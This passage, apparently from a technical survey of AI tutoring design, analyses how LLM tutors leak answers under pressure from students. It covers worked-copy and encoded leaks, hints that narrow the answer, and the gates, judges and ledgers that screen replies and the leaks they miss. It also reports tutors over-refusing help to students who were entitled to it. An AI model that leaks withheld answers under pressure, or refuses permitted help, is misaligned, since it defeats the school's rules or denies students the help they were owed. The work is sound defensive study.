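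The course as a whole had a clear benefit only in the second year, when students used it less, mastered a smaller share of sections and followed the standard order less closely. This makes it hard to argue that the course worked because people followed the mastery rule strictly. It doesn't show that ignoring the rule helped, since teachers had a year's experience by then and much else may have changed. The safest reading is that being moved on probably hurt the average reassigned student somewhat, and that some teachers had good reasons for moving students on.

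Students got round the rules by satisfying them without doing the thinking the designers wanted. The rules checked only a stand-in for that thinking, such as a click, a typed number or a completed section. The code already enforced those checks exactly, so more precise enforcement would not have helped. Teachers had to get a class through a syllabus by a certain date, and the designers had given them the authority to override the rules that held students back.

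A designer could stop teachers from moving students on, but the school could then ask for a different sequence or stop using the tutor. It is usually better to build the override into the controller. A teacher who opens the next topic for a student whose mastery estimate is 0.60 would enter a reason, such as "exam on Friday", and the controller would log it without changing the estimate. The next teacher could then see that the student has not mastered 3x + 5 = 20, and the school could see which topics its teachers keep skipping.

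## What goes wrong when a capable model words the decision

In the tutors that students gamed, people had written the hints in advance. Students could exploit the timing of hints, but a hint never contained more than its author had put in it. When a language model writes the reply, the student can get far too much help even if the controller sets the right help ceiling.

### Fixed, reviewed or live text

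A renderer can fill in templates, send replies that a language model wrote in advance, or generate each reply during the lesson. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues built and compared two versions of MWPTutor, one with stored replies and one with live replies.

Both versions use the same state machine. For each step of a solution, it moves through up to four kinds of reply, in an order taken from AutoTutor. For the first step of 3x + 5 = 20, they might be:

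1. Pump: "What should be the next step?"
2. Hint: "What is 3x worth without the extra 5?"
3. Prompt: "Subtract 5 from both sides. What do you get?"
4. Assertion: "3x = 15."

The code moves down the list if the student fails, and on to the next step of the solution if the student succeeds. The pump is always the same sentence. Automatic checks reject any hint or prompt that contains the result, and any hint that contains a word such as "subtract". A school with the disclosure rule would have to stop after the hint, because the prompt states the decisive step.

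In the live version, the model also receives the steps solved so far and the last four messages, and it may write up to three prompts before the assertion. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues tested both versions in early 2024 on 45 fairly hard word problems, with another language model playing the student.

| Tutor | Student reached the answer | Tutor gave the answer first |
|---|---|---|
| MWPTutor, stored replies | 96% | 11% |
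| MWPTutor, live replies | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with instructions only | 82% | 0% |

GPT-4 never gave away the final answer in this test, even without a controller, so the test provides no evidence that the controller prevents leaks. The controller helped with a different problem, which was that GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues report that GPT-4 did this in all eight of its failures, even though its prompt contained the right answer.

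Stored replies fitted the conversation less well than live ones. Human evaluators judged almost a third of the 102 stored hints redundant, compared with 12 of the 88 live hints. The redundant stored hints usually asked about a step that the student had just proposed.

The stored version also leaked an answer. In one step, the simulated student had to work out how much feed 20 chickens need in a day at 3 cups each. It got 60, multiplied that by three and answered 180. The code searched the message for the right number, found 60 and replied that 60 was correct. No reviewer of the stored sentences could have prevented this, because the sentence was harmless until the code filled its gap with the answer.

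A person can permanently correct a bad stored reply, but in the live version they can correct only the list of solution steps. Based on these results, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues recommend the live version wherever the tutor can call GPT-4 during lessons. For tutors in general, they suggest a combination might work best. For instance, a school could use stored replies during exams and before the first attempt, when a leak matters most, and live replies at other times.

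### Hiding the answer from the renderer

When a template produces the reply, leaving x = 5 out of the template keeps it out of the reply, but a capable language model can work it out from the equation. Hiding a password from the model works because the model can't calculate it from the rest of the conversation, but the answer to a school problem always follows from the problem. The help ceiling therefore limits what the controller asks the model to write, but not what the model can write.

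Hiding the answer should help more when the problem is too hard for the model to solve. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, using language models as both teachers and students on olympiad mathematics and linguistics puzzles. They gave some teachers the answer or the full solution and others neither. A separate model judged whether each reply leaked the answer, and no more than 5% did. The rate was lowest for teachers given neither, though the differences were mostly in smaller models.

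Hiding the answer also made the feedback less useful on some of these problems. When teachers from the Gemma 4 family had the answers to the linguistics puzzles, their students solved 46% within ten attempts, compared with 20% when the teachers did not. For 3x + 5 = 20, hiding the answer should have almost no effect on how useful the feedback is or on whether the model reveals the answer, because the model can solve the equation itself.

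A capable model can also solve problems the controller has never seen. A student can ask for a full solution to 4x + 7 = 31, as practice, and then copy the method. The reply would contain neither x = 5 nor 3x = 15, and it would say "subtract 7" instead of "subtract 5". Older tutors worked from a fixed bank of problems, so their designers rarely had to consider such requests.

*Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) tested such requests on two small language models, using 60 four-step word problems and scripted learners. Both models had instructions not to give away homework answers. The worked copies let the learner derive the original answer in 58% of attempts with one model and 100% with the other. Checking each reply for the answer did not lower either figure, and neither did tracking everything the tutor had revealed during the session.

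These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the percentages may not apply to a tutor built on a better model. It's also debatable whether a worked copy is a leak, because Pisan's ladder counts a worked example of a different problem as legitimate help, at rung H5. But if the controller only protects the original problem, a student can get H5 help under an H3 ceiling.

### Three questions that count as hints

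Suppose the student has typed 3x = 25, and the controller tells the renderer to ask one leading question without stating the answer. All three of these replies follow that instruction.

| Reply | What the student still has to do |
|---|---|
| "What happened to the 5 when you wrote that line?" | Find the mistake, choose the right operation and do both calculations |
| "Should the 20 have gone up by 5 or down by 5?" | Work out 20 − 5 and divide by 3 |
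| "Have you tried the whole number between 4 and 6?" | Type the answer |

The student has already made the 20 go up, so the second question leaves only one option. A search for "x = 5", "3x = 15" and "subtract 5" would flag none of the three.

Kadir defines pedagogical leakage broadly enough to cover the last two. The definition includes giving the answer or the decisive calculation without authorisation, and narrowing the search so much that the student no longer constructs the key step. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of fairness in AI tutors, also counts equivalent forms and parts of an answer as leaks. Its example is a tutor that replies "20 + 4" when the student should be working out 2 × 12.

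A test has produced something close to the third reply. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) gave tutor models the answers to mathematics problems and told them not to reveal them. Another language model, trained for the purpose, played a student who pressed for the answer. GPT-5 leaked the answer in only 4.58% of its responses. But in one conversation it narrowed the answer to a small range of whole numbers, such as between 9 and 11. The researchers did not count this as a leak, because the reply followed the instruction and did not state the answer. That is reasonable for measuring whether a model follows its instructions, but it means the 4.58% understates how much students could learn about the answers from the replies.

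Other models did much worse by the same narrow definition. Qwen2.5-32B leaked in 70% of conversations and the larger Qwen2.5-72B in 80%, so size alone did not help. A small change to the instructions, making the tutor write out its reasoning about how to guide the student before each reply, cut these figures to 3% and 8%. The study did not assess the quality of the hints, so it doesn't show whether the replies without leaks left the student much to do.

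Cupiał and colleagues published an example of successful feedback that shows how much a tutor can reveal while following an instruction not to give the final answer. The puzzle required four copies of a shape, each turned by a different amount. The teacher model did not draw the finished grid, but it listed the correct rotation for all four copies, and the student model then solved the puzzle. This was good feedback for that study, where the goal was success on the next attempt, but it would have left a human student nothing to discover.

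"Give a hint" is therefore a poor way to tell a language model the help ceiling. An instruction that specifies what must be left for the student, such as "the student must still choose the operation", is more precise. It also gives whoever judges the reply something definite to check.

### When a script decides and the model answers anyway

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* distinguishes between answers that a model leaks out of ordinary helpfulness and answers that it leaks because a student presses for them. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, measured both kinds of leak in a linear algebra tutor. Under their rule, a student who has mastered every concept that a question requires may have the answer, and any other student should be taught the missing concepts first.

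Their system applies this rule in three steps.

1. A language model breaks the question into one to six solution steps and matches each step to a concept from a fixed list.
2. A script compares those concepts with the ones the student has mastered.
3. If nothing is missing, the script sends the question to a model with instructions to answer it. Otherwise, it sends the question to a model with instructions to teach by asking questions.

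The researchers tested the system with and without two kinds of text that pressed for a direct answer. Every model in the system received this text along with the question, so that filtering the input could not explain any improvement. They used 200 student-question pairs and repeated the test three times.

The table shows how often the tutor withheld the answer from students who had not mastered the concepts. Each figure under pressure is for the kind of text that worked better against that model.

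| Model | Instructions only, under pressure | With the script, no pressure | With the script, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen3-80B | 0% | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 89% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 92% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 94% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 87% | 7% |

Under pressure, every model in the table did better with the script than with instructions alone. The script also reduced over-blocking. With instructions only and no pressure, Qwen3-80B gave the answer to 1% of the students entitled to it, compared with 100% when the script decided.

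But the same script achieved 92% with some models and 7% with another. The failure could have come from the controller's input or from the renderer. The model that identifies the concepts a question requires may have got them wrong, so that the script found nothing missing and sent the question to the answering model. Or the script may have correctly chosen the teaching model, which then gave the answer anyway.

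Zhao, Yu and colleagues do not report how often each failure occurred. After reading some of the outputs, they suggest that the smaller Qwen models are not good enough at following instructions. That could explain either failure, since the model that identifies the concepts also has to follow instructions.

Even without pressure, the models in the table gave the answer to between 6% and 13% of the students who should not have had it, and for Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-80B the figure hardly changed under pressure. This is weak evidence that the first model misread a few questions every time, though the published figures can't confirm it. Qwen3-32B's rate of correctly withholding the answer fell from 87% to 7% under pressure. The added text must have caused that fall, but both models received the text, so the fall does not show which of them failed.

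A developer could settle the question by logging the script's choice with each reply and counting how many answers came from the teaching model. In the algebra tutor, a teacher can label 3x + 5 = 20 in advance with the skills it requires, so no model has to work them out. Nothing the student types can then change the script's choice, but the teaching model could still give away the answer.

Newer models have replaced the ones in this table, and a current model might withhold the answer much more reliably. The newer tests by Cupiał and colleagues and Muttineni and colleagues used open models, many of them small, so they are a poor guide to the best models too. A school would have to test the model it plans to use, and test again whenever the supplier changes the model.

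### How the leaks changed as Pisan fixed them

Pisan computes the help ceiling from trusted state, so a student can't raise it by arguing for more help. The test runs on that tutor therefore show more clearly how a model behaves once the ceiling is set.

In each run, scripted students sent about two dozen messages, some honestly asking for help with a program and others trying to get the solution. A stronger language model judged the replies. Pisan wanted at least 95% of replies to stay within the ceiling under pressure. To limit over-blocking, Pisan also wanted the tutor's own judge to send back no more than 5% of its replies to honest requests.

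| Run | Replies within the ceiling | Honest help sent back | Problem found | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% reported, about 77% in reality | 43% | Fragments of code | Code removes every fragment when the ceiling allows none |
| 2 | 96% | 43% | Invented citations | The model may cite only material found for this reply |
| 3 | 96% | 0% | The exact bug, described in words | The model must point to the area and ask one question |
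| Final | 100% | 0% | | |

The 54% in the first run was partly a measurement error. The stronger model had not received the course material the tutor was citing, so it rejected genuine citations as unsupported. These mistaken rejections made up half of the apparent breaches. Pisan found the problem by sorting the rejections by cause and fixed it by giving the stronger model the same material.

The real breaches in that run were mostly fragments of code, such as the first line of a function or a template with blanks. The equivalent in algebra would be "3x = 20 − __", which leaves the student only a number to fill in. Pisan's code detector had let the fragments through because it allowed short examples, so Pisan added a strict mode that removes them when the ceiling permits no code.

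The judge still sent back 43% of honest help in the second run, even after Pisan had added the exception for students with faulty code. Pisan could not tell why until the system began recording the judge's reasons, which showed that the model had invented citations in about two thirds of these cases. To keep the tutor accurate, the controller had told the model to base every claim about the course on retrieved material, so when the search found nothing relevant, the model made up a plausible source.

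By this stage the model had stopped writing code where the ceiling forbade it, but it told a student "you wrote less-than-or-equal where you need less-than". That sentence contains no code, yet it leaves the student nothing to do but make the change. In the algebra tutor, "you added 5 where you needed to take it away" would give away the fix in the same way to the student who typed 3x = 25. Pisan responded with a more precise instruction for the lower rungs, which forbids naming the bug, the wrong symbol or the fix.

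This last repair is weaker than the first, in which ordinary code removes the fragments whatever the model writes. The ban on describing the bug is an instruction to the model, and Pisan's detector is not designed to recognise solutions in plain prose, so only a second language model can catch a violation. The tutor's 100% in the final run, on about two dozen scripted messages, therefore depends partly on one model following an instruction and another detecting when it doesn't.

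## Checking the reply before the student sees it

Once a model has written a reply, the program can still stop it. Developers were already doing this when their main worry was offensive language. In February 2024, the developers of Rori, a WhatsApp mathematics tutor for middle-school students in four African countries, added a short conversation about attitudes to learning in which GPT-3.5 wrote the replies live. The program checked every message from the student or GPT-3.5 against a list of curse words, and then a statistical model scored it for harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If a student's message was mildly offensive, the program asked for a more appropriate one, and if it was serious, the program stopped the conversation until a person had looked at it. Over eleven weeks and about 126,000 messages, the developers found nothing objectionable from GPT-3.5, and the filter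 flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000 student messages.

"Subtract 5 from both sides" would pass both of Rori's filters because it isn't offensive. A filter that enforces the disclosure rule needs as input the problem, its solution and how much help the student is currently allowed.

### A gate with one exit

Kadir built such a filter around a single release function. A turn goes through it as follows.

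1. The controller selects one of the five types of help, A0 to A4, that the learned policy also chose among. Each sets a limit on what the reply may disclose. For 3x + 5 = 20, A0 allows "What would you do next?", A1 a pointer to the part of the equation that needs attention, A2 the idea that both sides must stay equal, A3 the name of the operation, and A4 the worked solution. A4 also requires a trusted record that authorises the answer to this particular problem, such as an instructor's permission.
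2. The renderer drafts a reply.
3. The checker compares the draft with the reference solution. It looks for the answer, for numbers calculated on the way to it, and for equations, decisive operations and signs of encoded text.
4. In "high-assurance" mode, a verifier reads the draft together with the whole conversation and the reference solution. "Permissive" mode skips this step. The platform sets the mode, and nothing the student types can change it.
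5. If the required checks approve, the program sends the draft. If either check rejects it, or the verifier crashes, the program sends a fallback written for that level of help.
6. The program logs the student's state, the level, the draft, the reasons for each verdict and the reply it sent. The records are chained together by codes computed from their contents, so that a later alteration would show.

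Write y for the draft, a for the level of help, z for the authorisation record and H for the conversation so far. C is the checker's verdict, V the verifier's, and F the fallback. The release rule is then

G = C_a(y, z) and (the mode is permissive or V_a(y, H, z))

reply sent = y if G is true, F_a if G is false

The guarantee, or invariant, is that the model's own text reaches the student only when G is true. A developer can confirm this by reading the code, since it concerns only the path through the program. It doesn't guarantee that C and V will catch every leak. If both approve "Take five away from each side", the gate has worked as specified, but the student still receives the decisive step. The formula puts no condition on F, so the fallback is sent unchecked.

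The invariant gives little protection if text can reach the student without being checked. Security engineers call the requirement that nothing bypass the check "complete mediation". *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states it as a check on every access to every object. In a tutor, the check must also cover audio, lesson summaries and anything else the model produces outside the chat.

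Saltzer and Schroeder also distrust programs that remember the result of an earlier check, because permissions change. A tutor that reuses a stored, approved hint could send it after an exam has begun. *A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human-AI cocreation*, a 2026 design proposal for group creativity exercises, deals with this by having the controller confirm, just before delivery, that the activity is still current.

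Kadir's guarantee also assumes that the reference answer is right, the authorisation records are genuine, and student text cannot alter the gate's data. In Kadir's tests, the gate made no mistakes when a decision depended only on authorisation records. It accepted 60 legitimate requests, including 20 for an answer that a trusted record authorised. It rejected 20 requests from students who only claimed to have permission and 20 from students whose permission was for something else. The gate could also correct a model that helped too little. In a separate test of 20 authorised requests for the answer, the model gave it directly in only 14, and the gate replaced the other six drafts with a fallback that contained the answer.

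Checking what a draft reply means is much harder than looking up a permission. Saltzer and Schroeder left content-based protection out of their tutorial. They also warned that focusing on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the rest of the system.

### A reply that passes the number filter

Suppose the student has typed 3x = 25 and the controller has chosen A1. The model drafts this reply: "Nearly! Undo the addition on the left, do the same on the right, and tell me what 3x equals."

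A filter that searches the draft for 5, 15, "subtract" and a completed equation finds no match. But the draft reveals which operation to use and where to apply it, so the student only has to work out 20 − 5. The gate would therefore release a reply that breaks the disclosure rule.

The same filter would block good help. The answer and the constant in this problem are both 5, so a ban on 5 would block "What happened to the 5 when you wrote that line?", even though that question leaves all the work to the student. If the gate checked fallbacks, the ban would also block the teacher's own fallback, "Look again at what happened to the 5". A developer could exempt numbers that appear in the problem, but then "Try 5" would get through.

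A verifier can do better with a clear criterion. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) gives one in its instructions for models that judge tutoring conversations. A question that names, presupposes or performs the key step counts as stating it. However, those instructions also let the tutor name a method once the student has made an attempt. This student has made one, so the draft above would probably pass. But it is a leak under the school's disclosure rule, because the controller hasn't released the step. The verifier therefore needs the school's own rule, since a general instruction to look for leaks doesn't define what counts as one.

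*A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human-AI cocreation* makes the same distinction for creative work. The paper argues that checking the form of a question cannot determine whether the question has supplied the idea. It proposes having a model judge that, and testing the model against examples that people have labelled.

### What the gate did to 599 replies

To test the gate, Kadir had Gemini 3.5 write one reply to each of the 599 prompts used to compare the policies, then ran those replies through different versions of the gate. Three Gemini models judged the results without knowing which version had produced them. A reply counts as a leak in the table if at least two of the three judges flagged it. The last row is a separate comparison in which an older model wrote its own replies from a tutoring prompt.

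| Version | Replies replaced | Leaks | Flagged by at least one judge | Helpfulness (1 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 181 | 392 | 1.92 |
| Checker and fallback | 503 | 11 | 254 | 1.39 |
| Checker, verifier and fallback | 505 | 14 | 248 | 1.38 |
| Strict gate | 581 | 0 | 237 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 with a prompt, no gate | 0 | 19 | 143 | 1.90 |

The strict gate removed every leak by this measure, but it replaced 97% of the replies, so a student would mostly read prewritten text. Helpfulness fell about two thirds of the way to the bottom of the scale. At most 181 of the 581 replaced replies were leaks, so the gate also replaced at least 400 that a majority of the judges had no objection to.

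The fallback did nearly all the work. When the checker only logged its objections, the student got the same replies as with no gate. When a failed check triggered the fallback, leaks fell from 181 to 11. Adding the verifier brought no reliable gain. The checker had left it only 96 replies to read, and it blocked two of them. (The rise from 11 leaks to 14 can't all be due to the verifier, because only two replies changed. The judges must have scored at least one identical reply differently.)

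The last row complicates the case for the gate. Gemini 2.5, with only a tutoring prompt, leaked 19 times and was almost as helpful as the ungated Gemini 3.5. Both the model and the prompt were different, so the comparison doesn't show that a prompt works better than a gate. It does suggest fixing a leaky renderer before relying on a gate to catch its leaks. Kadir didn't run Gemini 2.5's replies through the checker, so we don't know how many it would have replaced.

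### Perfect on one test and useless on the next

The checker's test results suggest that rules of this kind can miss leaks they were not written to catch. Kadir first tried it on 200 examples written for the purpose, half of them leaks. It caught 40% of the leaks and passed only 20% of the harmless replies. After Kadir revised the rules to fit those examples, it caught every leak and passed every harmless reply. On a fresh set of 200, in which the leaks were encoded, it caught none of them, though it still passed 97% of the harmless replies.

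The rules had come to fit the wording of the examples, so the perfect score meant little. In a later live test of 240 conversations, the checker stepped in 99 times but missed all 12 replies that a majority of the judges called leaks.

The verifier, which Kadir designed afterwards, did far better than the checker. It caught 83 of the 100 leaks in the encoded set and passed 96% of the harmless replies. A developer who reported only the checker's score on the set it was tuned on would have seen no need for a verifier.

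Kadir then ran a stricter test of the whole gate, using both checks. An outside service timestamped the plan before the model wrote the replies. The test used 40 new problems and 12 ways of trying to extract an answer, which gave 480 conversations with 800 tutor replies. By the majority measure, 42 conversations contained a leak before the gate and 8 did after it. The gate missed seven of the original leaks, and a fallback introduced one in a conversation that had been safe. Six of the eight remaining failures came from attempts spread over several turns. Six of the eight also involved the same problem, so one badly covered exercise can account for most of a gate's failures.

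The gate replaced 336 of the 800 replies, and helpfulness fell by about 0.19 on the same scale from 1 to 2. The verifier blocked 219 of those replies and the checker blocked 117. The verifier probably helped, because the checker alone had missed all 12 leaks in the earlier live test. But nobody ran the new conversations with the checker alone, so the verifier's share of the improvement is unmeasured.

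An earlier attempt at this test failed because all 38 calls to the verifier returned an error. A gate that treats errors as rejections sends the fallback each time. That is the right default for the disclosure rule because the tutor leaks nothing, but in a school the tutor would also teach very little until somebody noticed the problem.

Three people also rated 120 pairs of replies from before and after the gate, without knowing which was which. Where a majority agreed, they found leaks in 32 of 117 drafts and 16 of 119 released replies. By their count the gate halved the leaks, a smaller improvement than the drop from 42 to 8. The model judges' majority flagged only about a tenth of the replies that the people called leaks, so the zero in the table is probably too low. The raters often disagreed, and Kadir added this comparison after planning the main test, so the exact figures are uncertain.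 All three raters found the released replies less helpful than the drafts. None of these tests measured whether students learned more or less.

### Rewriting before refusing

A gate that replaces every failed draft with fixed text discards whatever was good in the draft. Pisan's tutor first asks the model to try again, because students who meet too many refusals will go back to an unguarded chatbot. Pisan therefore counts blocking an honest question as a system failure, and the system fails its acceptance test if it blocks even one outright.

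The first check detects program code. It looks for blocks that resemble C++, with type names, braces and semicolons, and for encoded text that decodes to C++. It can run while the reply is still appearing on the screen, by holding back each code block until it is complete and then either showing it or replacing it with a line in the tutor's voice. This suits programming, where solutions usually come in marked blocks. An algebra tutor would have to hold back the whole reply, because the decisive step can appear in the middle of an ordinary sentence.

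A language-model judge catches some of what the detector misses. It checks turns that the program classes as risky, such as a question about code when the help ceiling allows no code. The judge receives the ceiling, the draft and the course material, and returns one of three verdicts: allow, revise or block. It also names the relevant rule and gives a one-sentence reason. After a "revise" verdict, the tutor model is told which rule it broke and gets one more try. If the detector still flags the new draft, the program sends a template that points the student in the right direction.

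This design has two gaps. The judge reads only risky turns, so it doesn't provide complete mediation for leaks in prose. And as Pisan describes the sequence, the second draft has to satisfy the detector but doesn't go back to the judge, so a rewrite that replaced a line of code with a plain description of the fix could get through.

The judge never sees the student's message, so the student can't try to manipulate it. But this also means the judge can't tell a leak from a confirmation. "Yes, 3x = 15 is right" gives away the decisive step unless the student has already typed it. *EduFair-Bench* explicitly allows a tutor to confirm what the student has already produced. For the algebra tutor, the controller could solve this by giving the judge a list of the student's correct steps from the log, which is trusted state, while still withholding the student's own words.

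*EduGuard* (2026), a design for another programming tutor, also allows only one rewrite, which keeps the wait short. It checks drafts for accuracy as well as leaks. The program splits the draft into separate claims and looks for support for each in the course material. If too many claims lack support, or the draft leaks, the model rewrites it using the verifier's feedback. The student gets a verified reply or, if the rewrite also fails, a refusal with some guidance.

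### A gate that remembers earlier sessions

Kadir's verifier checks only one conversation, and the gate can allow a worked example that matches the student's problem but uses different numbers. Muttineni and colleagues showed with their worked copies that a student could use such an example to solve the original problem. Their remedy is to keep a ledger for each student, which the gate checks before every release.

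The ledger treats a solution as a set of linked steps. It records D, the results the tutor has disclosed, and M, the methods it has shown in worked solutions. The gate adds to D and M whatever the new draft would disclose, then works out C, the set of results the student could then reach. A result belongs to C if it is in D, or if its method is in M and everything it depends on is already in C. The gate releases the draft only if the final answer is outside C and C covers no more than a fixed share, τ, of the steps. Steps the student has done correctly don't count towards this limit, so a student who is making progress can keep getting help.

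A student solving 3x + 5 = 20 has two results to reach, 3x = 15 and x = 5. A worked solution of 4x + 7 = 31 shows subtraction and division, so both methods enter M, both results enter C, and the gate withholds the solution. The gate compares the structure of the draft with the stored problem, so asking on another day or rewording the request makes no difference.

In tests with two small models, the ledger cut successful use of worked copies from 58% to 8% with one and from 100% to 18% with the other. Scripted honest learners still finished 98% of their problems. Most of the remaining leaks came from copies that the program failed to match to the original, so the gate's reliability depends on how accurately the model identifies the structure of each problem. When the learner asked for one intermediate result at a time, the ledger did no better than a gate that kept no record between sessions.

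The limit τ has to suit the problem. Muttineni and colleagues mostly used 0.5, on problems with at least four steps. In a two-step equation, a reply that states 3x = 15 discloses exactly half the steps. If the tutor hasn't yet shown this student how to divide, the gate releases the reply even though it breaks the disclosure rule. To prevent this, the school would need a lower limit or a separate ban on the decisive step. In a simulation, reducing τ from 0.5 to 0.25 cut leaks through requests split across sessions from 24.6% to 13.6%, but it also cut the share of problems that weaker honest learners finished from 94% to 86%.

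### Students who should have had the help

A tutor can withhold too many solutions even without a gate. When Zhao, Yu and colleagues gave models only tutoring instructions, and no student pressed for an answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite withheld the solution from every student who wasn't ready for it, but also from 82% of the students entitled to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 61% of the entitled students, and GPT-5 refused none. Under the researchers' mastery script, every model they tested answered all the entitled students.

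The controller made that repair before the model wrote anything. A check on the finished reply can remove help that exceeds the limit, but it can't detect that the limit is too low for a student who has been stuck for ten minutes.

Records of real lessons suggest that this matters. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) studied 1,260 sessions with a university chemistry tutor instructed never to solve the problem, and found 6,630 turns in which a student made an error, sounded unsure or asked for help. After the first such turn, 39.7% of students gave a fully correct answer next, compared with 18.8% after six or more consecutive turns of this kind.

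The tutor usually asked a question, and questions worked best when the student had only just got stuck. If a scripted question had failed, asking a second one led to a correct answer 28% of the time. Addressing the student's error instead led to one 40% of the time, but the tutor did this in only 88 cases. The tutor had repeatedly asked most of the students who gave up early about concepts they couldn't supply. It didn't choose its moves at random, and students who stay stuck are probably weaker to begin with, so these figures don't prove that a different reply would have helped them.

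A simple instruction to withhold the answer encourages this pattern. Ahtisham and colleagues replayed 150 of the difficult moments to a newer model, GPT-5.6, and told it to guide the student without giving the answer. It asked a follow-up question every time and never offered a partial answer or a hint.

A gate with one fallback per level would also repeat itself. If the model keeps drafting replies that fail the check, the student who typed 3x = 25 reads "Look again at what happened to the 5" three times in a row. The controller can count the blocked replies and switch to a different fallback after the first. A teacher can write that fallback in advance for the sign error, which model tracing has already identified in the student's work: "If 3x were 25, what would 3x + 5 be?" The student gets 30, sees that it should have been 20, and still has to work out how to correct the mistake.

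## Testing a claim of full compliance

For ES-LLMs, the tutor that uses rules to make decisions and a language model to word them, Kadir reports 100% adherence to teaching constraints such as the attempt rule. The same model working from a single prompt reached 62.4%. Both figures come from 2,400 simulated lessons. Six experts also compared dialogues from the two tutors and preferred ES-LLMs in 91.7% of their judgements. The study doesn't establish that students will never get a hint too early, though a school could easily read it as promising that.

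### Scoring the decision or the reply

Suppose a simulated student opens 3x + 5 = 20 and asks for help without trying anything. The controller outputs DENY_HINT, and the language model writes, "I need to see you try first. What could you take away from both sides?" This turn is a success if the evaluator scores the controller's action, but a breach if it scores the reply, because the reply's second sentence is a hint.

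Kadir doesn't say whether the simulation scored the controller's actions or the reply text, and describes no check of the text. The simulation seems to have scored the actions, because the standard deviation across the runs was 0.0. The design guarantees this unless the code has a bug, since DENY_HINT always suppresses the hint when the attempt count is zero. Simulating thousands of lessons is a reasonable way to look for bugs, but it doesn't test the renderer unless someone reads the output.

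The baseline had no controller, so its decisions existed only in its text. If the evaluator scored the text for the baseline and the action for ES-LLMs, the two percentages measure different things. A fair comparison would apply one test to the replies of both tutors. ES-LLMs might well still do better, since its renderer is at least told to refuse, but nobody can tell by how much. The paper also doesn't give the baseline's prompt, so readers can't check whether it included the attempt rule. Both tutors used GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, and Kadir concedes that a better-prompted baseline might change the comparison.

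Kadir lists the ruleset, the rating rubric and sample scenarios as open-source material. In one passage of the paper, the code chooses a single specialist and mutes the others, but in another it passes on an ordered list of decisions. The ruleset should settle which description is correct. But Kadir doesn't list the simulation's transcripts or scoring code, which an assessor would need to find out what the 100% refers to.

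One of Pisan's acceptance criteria has a similar weakness. It requires that no C++ solution "confirmed" by the tutor's code detector reach the student. The same detector removes the solutions it recognises, so the count will be zero whenever the program runs correctly. The criterion is useful for checking that the filter is on, but it is a poor measure of how many solutions get through. Pisan acknowledges that the detector misses solutions split across several code blocks, written in plain prose or written in another programming language.

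### The mastery gain paradox

In the simulation, estimated mastery rose by an average of 0.70 with the baseline and 0.40 with ES-LLMs. Kadir calls this the "mastery gain paradox" and attributes it to inflated estimates. The baseline gave 6.8 hints per dialogue, compared with 0.44 for ES-LLMs (about 15 times as many, though the paper reports 12), and students who receive that much help can appear to have learned more than they have.

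That explanation could be right, because BKT raises its estimate after a right answer, even if the student copied 3x = 15 from a hint without knowing the skill. In the school trial by Bastani and colleagues, students who had practised with an unguarded chatbot did worse on a later exam, which makes the explanation more believable for real students.

It is less convincing for simulated students. Kadir built each one from the four BKT probabilities, and nothing in standard BKT makes a hint harmful. If the 0.70 describes what the simulated students knew, then the baseline taught them more and ES-LLMs withheld useful help. If it describes only the tutor's estimate, then that estimate was far too high for the baseline. The 0.40 would need checking too, although it is probably less inflated because ES-LLMs gave so few hints.

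A simulation can easily separate these readings, as Doroudi and Brunskill's did, because the program has access to each student's true state. Kadir reports only one figure per tutor, labeled "Mastery Gain (BKT)". It would also help to know how the estimate treated hints. Many tutoring systems count a request for help as a wrong answer, and in that case 6.8 requests would have lowered the estimate.

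The spread of the results is a further reason for doubt. The standard deviation of the gain was 0.42 for ES-LLMs, larger than the average gain, and 0.19 for the baseline. Some simulated students may have gained a lot with ES-LLMs while many gained almost nothing. Kadir simulated four types of student, from struggling to high-performing, so a breakdown by type would show whether the strict tutor failed the weakest students.

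Kadir also reports that ES-LLMs was 3.3 times as efficient with hints, measured as mastery gain per hint (0.33 against 0.10). This measure relies on the same mastery gain that Kadir dismisses as inflated when explaining the paradox. The 0.33 is also puzzling, because the average gain of 0.40 divided by the average of 0.44 hints is 0.91. Calculating the ratio for each dialogue and then averaging could give a different result, but an average of 0.44 hints means that at least 56% of the dialogues had none. For those, the program had to divide by zero or substitute some number, and Kadir doesn't say which number. A tutor can also score well on this measure by giving very few hints.

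### Twenty-four dialogues, 144 opinions

The expert comparison is better evidence, though for a different claim. Six educators and educational researchers each compared the same 24 pairs of dialogues. They preferred ES-LLMs in 132 of the 144 judgements and the baseline in ten, with two ties. They also rated ES-LLMs higher on all seven qualities in the rubric, with the largest gap for scaffolding and guidance (4.67 against 2.68 out of 5). Six language models compared the same pairs and favoured ES-LLMs 114 times.

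Six ratings of the same dialogue still cover only one dialogue, so the sample of tutoring is 24 pairs, all on short mathematics problems. The result is lopsided enough to hold even with this sample. The order of presentation may be a flaw, because ES-LLMs is "Dialogue A" in every quoted expert comment that names a dialogue. If it always came first, the order may have favored it. A few quotations can't establish whether it always did, but the rating data would.

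The experts judged which tutor taught better and chose ES-LLMs, often because it refused to reward students who kept typing "idk" to get the answer. Their preference doesn't show that it refused every time.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose an assessor reads 24 of the algebra tutor's replies and finds that none breaks the disclosure rule. The tutor may still leak. If a fraction p of all its replies are leaks, and the replies are independent of each other, the probability of finding no leak among n of them is

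(1 − p)ⁿ

A tutor that leaks in one reply out of nine would pass this 24-reply test about 6% of the time. To find the highest leak rate that a clean test leaves reasonably open, statisticians usually set the probability to 5% and solve for p:

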